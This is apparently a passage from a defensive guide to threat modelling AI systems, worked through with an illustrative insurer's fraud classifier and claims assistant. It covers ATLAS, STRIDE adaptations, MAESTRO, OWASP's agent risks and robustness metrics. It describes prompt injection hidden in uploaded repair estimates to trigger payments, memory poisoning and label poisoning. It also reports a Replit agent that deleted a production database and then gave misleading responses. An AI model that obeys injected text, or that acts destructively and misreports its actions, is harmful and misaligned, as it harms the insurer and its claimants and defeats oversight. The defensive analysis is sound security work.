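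Mauri and Damiani use trees in the same way to decide which threats to drop. Their case study is a renewable energy company, Lightsource, which sends sensor readings from its solar power stations to a platform that trains a model to predict equipment failures. An attacker could tamper with the training data by injecting false readings or flipping the labels on real ones. Small computers at the power stations sign the readings, so the analyst can delete the branch for false readings. The branch for flipped labels stays, because the company adds the labels after the readings are signed.

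The insurer has the same weakness. A hash made when a photograph arrives shows whether anyone has altered it since, but doesn't cover the fraud label, which staff add weeks later. The labels need their own record, naming whoever set or changed each one.

### ATLAS, ATT&CK and a chain that uses both

Teams can check their lists against catalogues of known attacks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK for conventional computer systems and ATLAS for AI systems. In both, a tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

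ATLAS includes techniques from real incidents, demonstrations by red teams (testers who attack a system as an adversary would) and academic research. These sources provide very different grades of evidence, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a field that records the grade for each technique. For instance, a technique marked "feasible" has worked in a research setting. An insurer with a small team could reasonably begin with the techniques with stronger evidence.

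ATLAS, the AI catalogue, grew out of ATT&CK. Of the 16 tactics and 30 techniques ATLAS had at the time of MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes, 14 tactics and several techniques came from ATT&CK. By September 2025 ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Two months later it had 84 and 42, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that takes its figures from MITRE's change log. The total is probably higher now, since Cunningham (2026), who manages research at MITRE, reported another round of new techniques and case studies in May. MITRE (2026) numbers this year's edition of the data file 2026.07. ATT&CK is still much larger, with 227 techniques for business systems alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October.

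An attack on the insurer could easily use techniques from both. In this invented example, a fraud ring has already made several false claims, and every photograph in them shows the same small sticker on the car.

| Step | What the fraud ring does | Technique | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a conference paper by the insurer's data scientists about the classifier | Searching the victim's published research | ATLAS |
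| 2 | Emails a claims handler a link to a false login page | Phishing | ATT&CK |
| 3 | Logs in with the handler's password | Use of a valid account | ATT&CK |
| 4 | Changes the labels on the sticker photographs from "fraudulent" to "honest" | Poisoning training data | ATLAS |
| 5 | Files new false claims with the sticker after the next retraining | Evading the model | ATLAS |

The security team might detect the strange login in March, reset the password and close the incident. In June the data scientists might notice that the classifier was missing slightly more fraud and attribute it to a change in the claims. To connect the two events, somebody has to know that the stolen account could change labels. MITRE's analysts look for such connections in real incidents. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) reports that the analysts mapped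 attacks involving OpenClaw, an AI agent, to find the chokepoints, the techniques attackers rely on. In the insurer's chain the chokepoint is the staff login, and requiring a second approval for label changes would help protect the labels if that login were stolen.

A catalogue can only contain attacks that somebody has noticed and written up. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. They say that several were missing from ATLAS, including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces. They used a language model to extract the threats from more than 300 articles, so some of these gaps may be errors or differences in wording, and MITRE has since added a good deal to ATLAS. Even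 so, a team shouldn't drop a threat just because it has no entry in the catalogue.

### Ranking the threats

By now the insurer may have 40 threats and enough money to deal with ten. The most common way to rank them is to score likelihood *L* and impact *I* from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do this, giving a likelihood of 1 to attacks that need large resources and have no public tools, and 5 to attacks that almost anyone can carry out with automated tools. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and 5 or less is low.

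These scores are ordinal, so they give the order of the ratings but not the distance between them. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2 but not necessarily twice as high, which is how multiplication treats it. Multiplication also gives a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score as a constant nuisance (5 × 1).

Suppose each step up the insurer's likelihood scale means an event happens ten times as often, and each step up its impact scale means a loss ten times as large. A likelihood of 3 means once a year, and an impact of 2 means a loss of $10,000.

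| | A flood of documents stops the assistant for a day | Someone leaks every claimant's medical reports |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3 (once a year) | 1 (once in 100 years) |
| Impact | 2 ($10,000) | 5 ($10 million) |
| Likelihood × impact | 6, medium | 5, low |
| Expected loss per year | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Multiplying the scores puts the flood first, even though the leak comes out ten times larger when the underlying quantities are multiplied. On scales like these, the team should add the scores, because adding levels corresponds to multiplying the underlying amounts. The sums, 5 for the flood and 6 for the leak, give the right order. The mistake could matter because a $10 million loss is far above the limit at which the chief executive has to decide, and a threat rated "low" may never be reported to the chief executive.

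Expected loss has its own weakness, since nobody can check a claim that something happens once in 100 years. If the true figure were once in 1,000 years, the two threats would have the same expected loss. The insurer should write down a range for each estimate and show the worst case separately.

Rankings can also depend on who does the scoring. Mauri and Damiani rate the solar company's threats with DREAD, an older method that averages scores from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Tampering scores 4.4 and spoofing 4.0, both medium. The two would have tied if the analyst had given tampering a 5 for damage instead of a 7. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective, and they use it only for a quick first assessment.

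Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a more elaborate score. They sorted more than 1,200 incidents from the AI Incident Database into 29 groups of vulnerabilities and took each group's likelihood from how often such incidents appear in the database. They then put likelihood and impact through a curve, with *k* = 3 in their demonstration:

$$U = 1 - e^{-k\,(L/5)(I/5)}$$

The final score is a weighted sum of *U* and five modifiers between 0 and 1:

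$$0.35\,U + 0.15\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,T + 0.10\,E + 0.15\,R$$

*C* stands for the sensitivity of the setting, *G* for the level of regulation and oversight, *T* for technical exposure, *E* for the deployment's exposure to the public, and *R* for the risk that remains after safeguards. The modifiers improve on the simple product because the same weakness matters more in a hospital's diagnostic tool than in an internal experiment.

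They do not help the insurer to rank threats within one system if every threat gets the same modifiers, as in the CORTEX demonstration. All 29 groups then receive the same 0.4375 from the modifiers, so likelihood times impact alone determines their order. The flood of documents would score 0.617 and the leak of medical reports 0.595, which is still the wrong order. The scores also fall in a narrow range, from 0.438 for a threat with a likelihood of zero to 0.770 for the worst possible threat, so nothing in that system can reach the "critical" band, which starts at 0.85.

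The curve flattens as risk increases, although Muhammad and colleagues say that it makes high-risk combinations rise disproportionately. The first five points of *L* × *I* add 0.451 to *U*, and the last five add 0.041. The paper's likelihoods are also doubtful, because a database of public reports contains only the incidents that people noticed and reported. One group with three recorded incidents has a likelihood of zero. The scores barely move in the paper's uncertainty simulations (the standard deviations are between 0.011 and 0.015), mainly because likelihood and impact vary by only 10% either way, whereas two analysts could easily differ by a whole level.

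A short list with dollar ranges would be more useful to the insurer than a composite score with three decimal places. CORTEX's modifiers might still help a CISO with 50 AI systems decide which to examine first.

### Choosing mitigations and recording what remains

In 2022, Mauri and Damiani knew of no catalogue of security controls made specifically for machine learning. NIST's overlays and ISO/IEC 27090 have since filled part of that gap. The team still has to choose among the controls, and the attack tree helps by showing which ones block several routes at once.

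If claimants change their bank details 6,000 times a year and each telephone call takes three minutes, staff spend 300 hours on the calls, which costs about $12,000 at $40 an hour. In the illustrative figures used earlier to set the chief executive's limit, the average loss from hidden instructions was only $5,000 a year. That average alone would not justify the calls, but the insurer should probably pay for them because the worst-case loss was $1 million and the calls also stop fraud by telephone and through stolen passwords.

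The last step is a record that the person who accepts the risk can read in a few minutes.

| Threat | Mitigation | What remains | When to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction diverts a payment | Remove the permission; confirm new details by telephone | The assistant may still write a misleading summary or email data to a stranger | The supplier changes the model, or the assistant gains a tool |
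| Stolen login changes fraud labels | Second approval; dated copies of the labels | Two employees who work together | Staff change more than 1% of old labels in a month |
| Doctored photograph passes as honest | Train on blurred and cropped photographs; send a random 2% of passed claims to investigators | Some fraud still gets through | The random checks find more fraud than last quarter |
| Leak of medical reports | Let the assistant read only the open claim; require the supplier to delete prompts | A break-in at the supplier | The contract comes up for renewal |

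The fourth column is there because the record goes out of date. Mauri and Damiani say that nobody can list every failure of a machine-learning system at first, so analysts need to update the list as they learn about the system and as new research appears. A team that finished its threat model in September 2025 would have been missing at least 18 new ATLAS techniques by November.

The case study in the 2026 STRIDE-AI paper shows how easily a team can overstate what a mitigation has achieved. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz attacked a test chatbot with 50 prompts, three times each. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the text of customers' emails. The share of successful attacks fell from 80% to 15%, so they lowered the likelihood score from 4 to 2, which moved the risk from critical to medium. The percentages for each type of attack must be rounded, since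 85% of 30 attempts is not a whole number. They don't report any attacks designed to bypass the new markers. They judged success by what the chatbot wrote, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an attacker could have reached a real database.

### Does threat modelling find the threats?

Precision and recall measure the quality of a team's threat list. Precision is the share of listed threats that are real, and recall is the share of real threats that are listed. If a system has 20 real threats and a team lists ten threats, eight of them real, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Poor precision wastes time, but poor recall is worse because nobody protects against a threat that is not on the list.

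Before the current interest in AI, Scandariato and colleagues tested STRIDE with master's students who analysed a conventional software system. Few of the threats they listed were wrong, but the students missed more threats than they found. Professionals might do better, although they tend to have larger systems to analyse and less time to do it.

The older research on machine learning mostly concerns what practitioners do and think. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. In a more recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), respondents rate from 1 to 5 how concerned they would be about each of the six STRIDE threats in machine learning. Such answers help with planning training, but a data scientist who is very concerned about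 tampering can still fail to notice that anyone in the claims department can change the fraud labels.

Grofsky (2025) came closer to testing results with AegisShield, a tool that uses generative AI to write threat models. He compared more than 8,000 threats from the tool with 243 that experts had listed in 15 published case studies. The tool's threats were similar in meaning to the experts', and the tool matched 85.4% of its threats to a technique in ATT&CK. This suggests that it can produce a plausible first draft, which would help a small firm with no specialist. The comparison doesn't establish recall, because the experts may have missed threats themselves, and with over 30 generated threats for every expert one, some resemblance is easy to achieve. A match in ATT&CK shows that a technique exists, not that the system being modelled is vulnerable to it. Grofsky also cites Grosse and colleagues'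 criticism that threat-modelling frameworks for AI often assume unrealistic conditions.

Neither STRIDE-AI method has had a test of this kind. Mauri and Damiani applied theirs to one energy company, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz applied theirs to one chatbot. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say that different analysts might reach different scores and that they plan a study with several assessors. A proper trial would give several teams the same AI system with known weaknesses, have some use ordinary STRIDE and others an adapted version, and compare their precision and recall. For now, the case for adapting STRIDE to AI rests on the reasonable argument that people find more of what they have been told to look for.

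The insurer can roughly check its recall by having two teams model the claims service separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 real threats, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's threats, so if the teams worked independently, it has probably found about half of all the threats. The total is then about 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together the teams have found 25, so about five are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams have the same blind spots, so at least one team should include a data scientist who knows how to fool an image classifier.

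## Threat modelling for AI agents

The insurer agreed to revisit its threat model whenever the assistant gained a tool. Suppose the head of claims now wants the assistant to approve payments of up to $500 without human review (all figures for the claims service are illustrative). The assistant was already an agent because it could query the database and send email, but this change would also let it move money.

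*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) reports that developers are putting agents into production before anyone has modelled the threats. The claim is plausible but unmeasured, since it is based on conversations with security teams. Huang also created MAESTRO, the framework the paper promotes.

### What changes when a model can act

An instruction hidden in a document affects only one task if the model has no memory, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks can carry it into later ones. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the long-term memory and affected its behaviour weeks later. He adds that developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining. A change that would once have gone through a controlled training process can then happen while the system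 is running, without review.

Each tool gives an agent permissions that an attacker may be able to use, and tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, give the example of one agent that can only read customer records and another that can only send email. If the first passes its results to the second, customer data can leave the company even though neither agent has exceeded its permissions.

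An agent also acts under somebody's identity. If the assistant logs in as the claims handler who opened the file, it can do everything that handler can, and the log records the payment under the handler's name. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful token (a credential that software presents in place of a password) and accidentally passes it to a less privileged agent. An attacker then gets the second agent to delete a private code repository. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider tricks it into misusing real authority. The insurer should give the assistant its own account, with a token that works for one claim and expires when the claim closes.

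Instructions can also come from other agents. A repair shop's agent might send estimates straight to the assistant, and anyone who can email the shop may be able to influence what its agent sends. The insurer should therefore trust those messages no more than it trusts a claimant's upload.

These changes make agents awkward to draw on an ordinary threat-modelling diagram. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a blog post from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, points out that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The insurer's team can avoid this problem by drawing the assistant's model, memory, tools and account as separate boxes, with a trust boundary wherever text from outside can influence the next box.

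### From upload to payment

Suppose a policyholder wants money for damage that never happened and uploads a false repair estimate containing a hidden instruction to approve the claim.

| Stage | What happens | What could stop it | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The estimate enters the claim file | Software removes hidden text, but misses some | Filter |
| Reading | The model follows the instruction | Nothing dependable | None |
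| Memory | The assistant saves a note that this repair shop needs no checks | The assistant can save notes only inside the open claim | Permission |
| Request | The assistant asks the payment tool for $480 | The tool rejects amounts over $500 and second payments on a claim, so this request passes | Permission |
| Approval | The request waits for a decision | A claims handler reads the estimate and refuses | Approval |
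| Release | The finance system prepares the payment | Finance staff confirm the job with the repair shop, using contact details that the assistant cannot change | Separation of duties |

Separation of duties means that no one person or program can complete a sensitive transaction alone. The assistant would break this separation if it could also log in to the finance system.

The approval stage works only if the handler reads the estimate itself. Sotiropoulos describes a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements, but a poisoned memory entry had influenced that verification. Nguyen and colleagues add that a reviewer who receives too many requests starts approving them unread. They also warn about systems that approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. The insurer's system should instead refuse any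 request that nobody answers in time.

The payment permission also breaks the least-privilege rule that David C passed on. Claimants cannot approve their own claims, so an assistant that has read a claimant's estimate should not be able to approve claims either. The insurer could instead have the assistant copy the amount, date and repair shop into fixed fields. Ordinary software with no access to the estimate's text would then decide whether the claim qualifies. A dishonest claimant can still supply false facts, but insurers have long experience with that kind of fraud.

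### MAESTRO's seven layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), which divides an agent system into seven layers.

| Layer | What it contains | Example in the claims service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | The supplier's model has a backdoor |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document stores | Someone alters the stored policy wordings |
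| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | A software library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | An intruder reaches the server that holds the assistant's token |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Someone edits the logs to hide a payment |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across the other layers, including AI security tools | A fraudster gets past an AI fraud monitor |
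| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, business applications and other agents | A fake repair-shop agent sends estimates |

The team breaks its system into these layers, lists the threats in each, looks for threats that cross layers, rates them, plans mitigations, and then applies and monitors them. The search across layers is the most useful addition to STRIDE. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure in layer 4 and alters data in layer 2, which corrupts the next update of the model in layer 1. If a different team is responsible for each layer, none of them would see the whole attack.

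STRIDE's tampering category covers data poisoning, and Mauri and Damiani had already adapted STRIDE to machine learning, so Huang overstates the gap when he says that it lacks the scope to address such attacks. His criticism is stronger on autonomy, because STRIDE has no obvious category for agents that collude or for an agent that pursues the wrong goal. Unlike MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, MAESTRO starts from the parts of a system, so analysts can use it to identify attacks that nobody has yet recorded. However, its lists don't include grades for the evidence behind each threat, which ATLAS now provides.

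### ASTRIDE and the OWASP list

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", which includes prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe use of tools and subversion of the model's reasoning. An analyst working through the categories would then consider prompt injection without having to fit it into an older one.

The new category is defined by the kind of system under attack, whereas each of the other six corresponds to a security property that the team would need to restore. The new category can therefore overlap with the others. A hidden instruction that causes a payment, for example, belongs both there and under elevation of privilege. This overlap probably does little harm in a short checklist, provided the team counts the threat once.

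Bandara and colleagues also built a tool that applies the method automatically. Three models that can interpret images examine a diagram of the system, and a language model combines their findings into one threat model. The researchers trained and tested the tool on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with labelled threats, reserving a sixth of them for testing. Good results on such data would show that the tool can reproduce the labels, but not that it can find a threat in the insurer's own diagram, especially if the team forgot to draw the permission that creates the threat.

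OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, instead listed ten risks. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list that December in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

| Risk | Example in the claims service |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | An estimate redirects the assistant from summarising to approving |
| Tool misuse | The assistant emails a medical report to the wrong person |
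| Identity and privilege abuse | The assistant uses a manager's login |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update makes a document-reading add-on malicious |
| Unexpected code execution | The assistant runs a script that it found in an upload |
| Memory and context poisoning | A saved note exempts a repair shop from checks |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A fraudster forges a message from a repair shop's agent |
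| Cascading failures | One false fraud alert makes linked agents freeze hundreds of payments |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A handler approves a claim because the summary sounds certain |
| Rogue agents | The assistant approves payments that nobody requested |

STRIDE has no category that naturally covers a handler who trusts a confidently worded summary too much. ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it is a poor guide to cascading failures and rogue agents, which can occur without an attacker. The OWASP list is also short enough to use in one meeting.

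According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to its list of ten AI agent risks, and a board including representatives of NIST and the European Commission reviewed it. The list therefore reflects broad expert judgement rather than a count of how often each failure happens. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as built from real incidents, but the announcement by Sotiropoulos and colleagues names an incident for only six of the ten risks. It names none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust.

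### How much do the frameworks cover?

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 security frameworks cover multi-agent systems. They began with 86 chapters of technical description and prompted a generative AI model to find threats in each part and explain why each threat went beyond the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates, and a professional with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems did the first review. The published taxonomy has 193 main threats in nine categories. The researchers scored every framework against every threat on a three-point scale, with an average of 2 as the minimum they expected.

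Guidance from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the list of ten, had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and did best on the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office did best on development and operation. Across all 16 frameworks, the weakest categories were non-determinism (an agent can respond differently to the same input), with an average score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Five of the threats had no coverage in any framework.

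Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers most of any category, which is hard to reconcile with OWASP's overall score of 65.3%. This may be because the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be 1.96, slightly below the midpoint, and a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%.

The method favours low scores because it tests frameworks written for single models against threats chosen because they go beyond single models. An AI framework might also reasonably leave some familiar threats, such as a compromised certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for the identity of computers), to general security guidance. A check by one certified professional is weak validation for a list that a model drafted, and the full literature survey for each threat was still under way.

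Most importantly, coverage measures what a document mentions, so it cannot show that a team using OWASP's guidance finds more threats than one using STRIDE. The insurer could still use the two weakest categories as reminders to repeat each test several times and to check what data the assistant can send out.

### A trial of MAESTRO on one agent

In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built a prototype agent that monitors network traffic and used MAESTRO to list ten threats to it. They rated each threat from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and exploitability, and multiplied the ratings. They then tried out two of the threats on a single machine.

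The first test replayed traffic from a denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The time between updates to the agent's dashboard grew from the normal seven or eight seconds to more than 13 seconds. Elsewhere the paper says updates slowed by a factor of about 13, which would mean a gap of at least 90 seconds, so the two figures cannot both be right. The second test added 20 false records of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent then recorded traffic for much longer than before, and the oversized files slowed its detection of attacks.

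The tests show that both attacks can work against this prototype, but provide almost no evidence for MAESTRO, because a team using STRIDE would have listed the same two threats under denial of service and tampering. Zambare and colleagues had no second team using another method, and they didn't test the other eight threats or their proposed mitigations. They also edited the history file by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how an outsider would get access to it.

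Their ratings are shaky too. They gave poisoning of the agent's stored knowledge the lowest exploitability rating and a total score of 9, but after the test they called the attack low-effort. With the highest exploitability rating, it would have scored 27, level with the top threat. Four of the ten threats also have a different main layer in the risk ranking than in the earlier mapping, which suggests that MAESTRO's layers are hard to apply consistently.

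A single demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the attack succeeds when the result depends on a language model's response. After one success in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

### Limiting authority

The $500 limit is a rule in ordinary software, and a tester can check it by requesting $500.00 and then $500.01. A reviewer can also read the code that makes the decision. The wording of a claimant's document cannot affect that decision, because the code never receives the document.

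Resistance to persuasion is harder to verify because it depends on every text anyone might write. If 3,000 attempted injections all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below about 0.1% (3 ÷ 3,000, a standard approximation at 95% confidence), but a fraudster may still succeed with a kind that the testers never tried.

Limiting an assistant's authority also limits the loss. If the payment tool stops after $60,000 in a day, an attacker who controls the assistant completely can take no more than that each day through the tool. This works only if the assistant has no other route to the money and all copies of it share the same daily total. It also doesn't prevent misuse within the limit. Sotiropoulos reports that in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that began with an email, the data leaked under the victim's own permissions.

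Tighter limits make the assistant less useful. Suppose 40,000 claims a year are for $500 or less, 15,000 of those are for $200 or less, and each takes a handler six minutes at $40 an hour. Reviewing a payment the assistant has prepared takes two minutes.

| Arrangement | Value of staff time saved per year | Most an attacker could take in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic payments up to $500, daily cap of $60,000 | $160,000 | $60,000 |
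| Automatic payments up to $200, daily cap of $10,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| A handler reviews every payment up to $500, daily cap of $60,000 | $107,000 | $60,000, if the handler approves everything unread |

Lowering the limit to $200 costs the insurer $100,000 a year in staff time, even if no one attacks. Faster checking may be a cheaper way to reduce the risk. With the $500 limit, four days of undetected theft could cost $240,000, just under the $250,000 that the head of claims is allowed to accept. A fifth day would bring the total to $300,000, and the chief executive would have to decide whether to accept the risk.

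A patient fraud ring could stay far below the daily cap. Three false payments of $480 each working day would total $360,000 over 250 days. If finance staff investigated a random 2% of payments and recognised every false one they investigated, they would catch the first after about 17 working days on average. The ring would have taken roughly $24,000 by then. The insurer therefore needs random checks as well as the cap.

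Removing tools that the assistant rarely needs might improve its work as well as its security. Nguyen and colleagues cite benchmark tests in which agents with more than 20 tools chose the wrong one up to half the time.

### The agent as a possible insider

An agent may also take an unauthorised action without an attacker prompting it. Sotiropoulos cites a coding agent from Replit that invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database, and then gave misleading responses instead of reporting the deletion. In his slides, he classifies this as a rogue agent and advises security teams to treat unusual agent behaviour as they would an insider threat. Bishop Fox gives similar advice.

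A threat model for a dishonest employee starts from what the employee's access would allow, and the insurer can examine the assistant in the same way without assuming that it has a motive. An unrequested payment costs the same whether it came from a hidden instruction, a mistake or a goal the model acquired in training. The payment limit, the daily cap and the separate finance system work in all three cases, whereas a filter for hidden text helps only with hidden instructions.

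Some measures against insiders don't transfer to AI agents. The prospect of dismissal or prosecution may discourage a claims handler from stealing, but the insurer cannot count on it to influence a model. Investigators also can't rely on the assistant's account of what it did, so the payment tool and the database should themselves record every request, in logs that the assistant has no permission to change.

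Separation of duties needs care when both parties are models. Suppose the insurer adds a second model to check the first, and a malicious estimate has a 2% chance of misleading each one. If their errors are independent, the estimate will mislead both 0.04% of the time. If the second model is a copy of the first and reads the same estimate, the same text may mislead both, and the joint failure rate could remain close to 2%. A handler who reads the original estimate, or fixed rules that never process its text, would be a more independent check.

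## Measuring how well a model resists attack

The 2% chance that a malicious estimate misleads the insurer's assistant was an invented figure. A real figure has to come from tests. The same model can score 0% in one test and 75% in another, depending on who attacks it, how many attempts they get and what counts as success.

The fraud classifier is easier to measure than the assistant. Its input is a grid of numbers and it has only two answers, refer the claim or pass it, so testers can define a small change to a photograph exactly. Nobody has a comparable definition of a small change to the meaning of a repair estimate. (The insurer's test results below are all illustrations.)

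### Accuracy on altered photographs

Accuracy under bounded perturbation, or robust accuracy, is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each one within a fixed limit ε. For *n* photographs *x* with true labels *y*, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 when the classifier *f* is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a photograph counts as a failure if even one change within the limit makes the classifier wrong. The tester chooses the photographs, the limit and how to measure the size of a change, for example by the largest change to any one pixel.

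No one can try every possible change, so testers run an attack program and count the photographs the model still classifies correctly. Their figure is too high whenever a better attack exists. Suppose the insurer's classifier gets 940 of 1,000 photographs right, and a quick attack makes it get 300 of those wrong. The tester would report a robust accuracy of 64%. A slower attack that made it get 520 of the 940 wrong would lower the figure to 42%, with no change to the classifier.

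The limit on pixel changes can also mislead, because it can leave out realistic attacks. Blurring or cropping a photograph changes many pixels by a large amount, which exceeds most limits, but a person still sees the same dented door. The attackers who fooled the phishing-page detector used edits of this kind.

Robust accuracy also depends on the mix of honest and fraudulent photographs. If 950 of the 1,000 are honest, a classifier that passes everything catches no fraud but still has a robust accuracy of 95%, because no alteration can change its answer. Honest claimants don't try to get themselves flagged, so the insurer should calculate robust accuracy on the fraudulent photographs alone and report the error rate on honest ones separately.

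### A guarantee for small changes

Robust accuracy depends on the best attack anyone has tried, while a certified radius is a distance within which the classifier's answer provably stays the same, whatever the attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter obtained such a guarantee by adding random noise to the image (*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, 2019).

In their method, software makes many copies of a photograph and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy. The classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability *p*, then with two classes the radius is

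$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the photograph by δ, the whole cloud of copies shifts by δ too, and most of it still covers the same ground. In the worst case the classifier's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, and the probability of the original label falls to

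$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

With the same σ and *p*, a shift of 0.5 can reduce the majority's share of the vote from 99% to no less than 91%. A shift of 1.16 can reduce it to 50%, at which point the majority may change. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the argument, with Gaussian noise on continuous data as only one example. The method requires a way to bound how much a vote can change when the noise distribution moves.

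Testers don't know *p* exactly, so they estimate a lower bound from a sample of copies. If 100 copies all get the same label, the 95% lower bound on *p* is 0.970 and the radius is 0.94. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises to 1.72. At four photographs per claim and 10,000 copies per photograph, the insurer would run its classifier 4.8 billion times a year.

The radius is also smaller than it sounds. It is a straight-line distance calculated across all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). An attacker who spread a change of 1.16 evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph could alter each by 0.003, which is less than one step between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee, as is almost any visible sticker.

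The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which votes over noisy copies, and not to the original one. It ensures that the answer stays the same within the radius, but that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least a stated size. More noise can enlarge the radius but also hides detail, which lowers *p* and ordinary accuracy. A certificate for the finished classifier does not protect against poisoned training labels or a fraudster who photographs a different car.

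For the insurer, a certified radius is probably most useful for comparing two ways of training the classifier. It is a poor guide to how much fraud will get through, because a fraudster has no reason to keep changes within that radius.

### Identifying people in the training data

To measure membership inference, testers need some records that were in the training data (members) and some that were not (non-members). The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies as members. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members.

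Average accuracy doesn't show the worst breaches of privacy. Suppose testers have 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. One attack identifies 100 members with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Its accuracy is only 50.25%, barely better than chance, but it has exposed 100 people. Another attack labels 60% of members and 40% of non-members as members. Its accuracy is 60%, but no individual identification is reliable because 40% of them are wrong.

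*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) therefore argues for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low fixed false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Earlier work often reported results equivalent to false-positive rates between 3% and 40%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the low-compute attack described earlier, which compares a record's loss with a threshold, identified 0% of members.

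*LeakBoost* (2026) still uses this convention as a main measure, together with a partial AUC, which summarises the attack's performance across low false-positive rates. The full AUC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. The paper includes it only for comparison with older studies, because much of that area comes from false-positive rates too high to matter.

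The insurer would need a lot of photographs to use this measure. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, an attack would wrongly identify about one in 100,000 non-members as a member, so a test with 2,000 non-members cannot establish a rate that low. A good score applies only to the attacks tested, and a stronger attack might identify more people.

### Attack success, usefulness and false alarms

The main measure for the assistant is the attack success rate, which can be calculated in two ways. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, where a scenario is a particular task combined with a particular malicious goal. If testers make 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios and succeed once in each, the attempt-level rate is 0.5% and the scenario-level rate is 100%.

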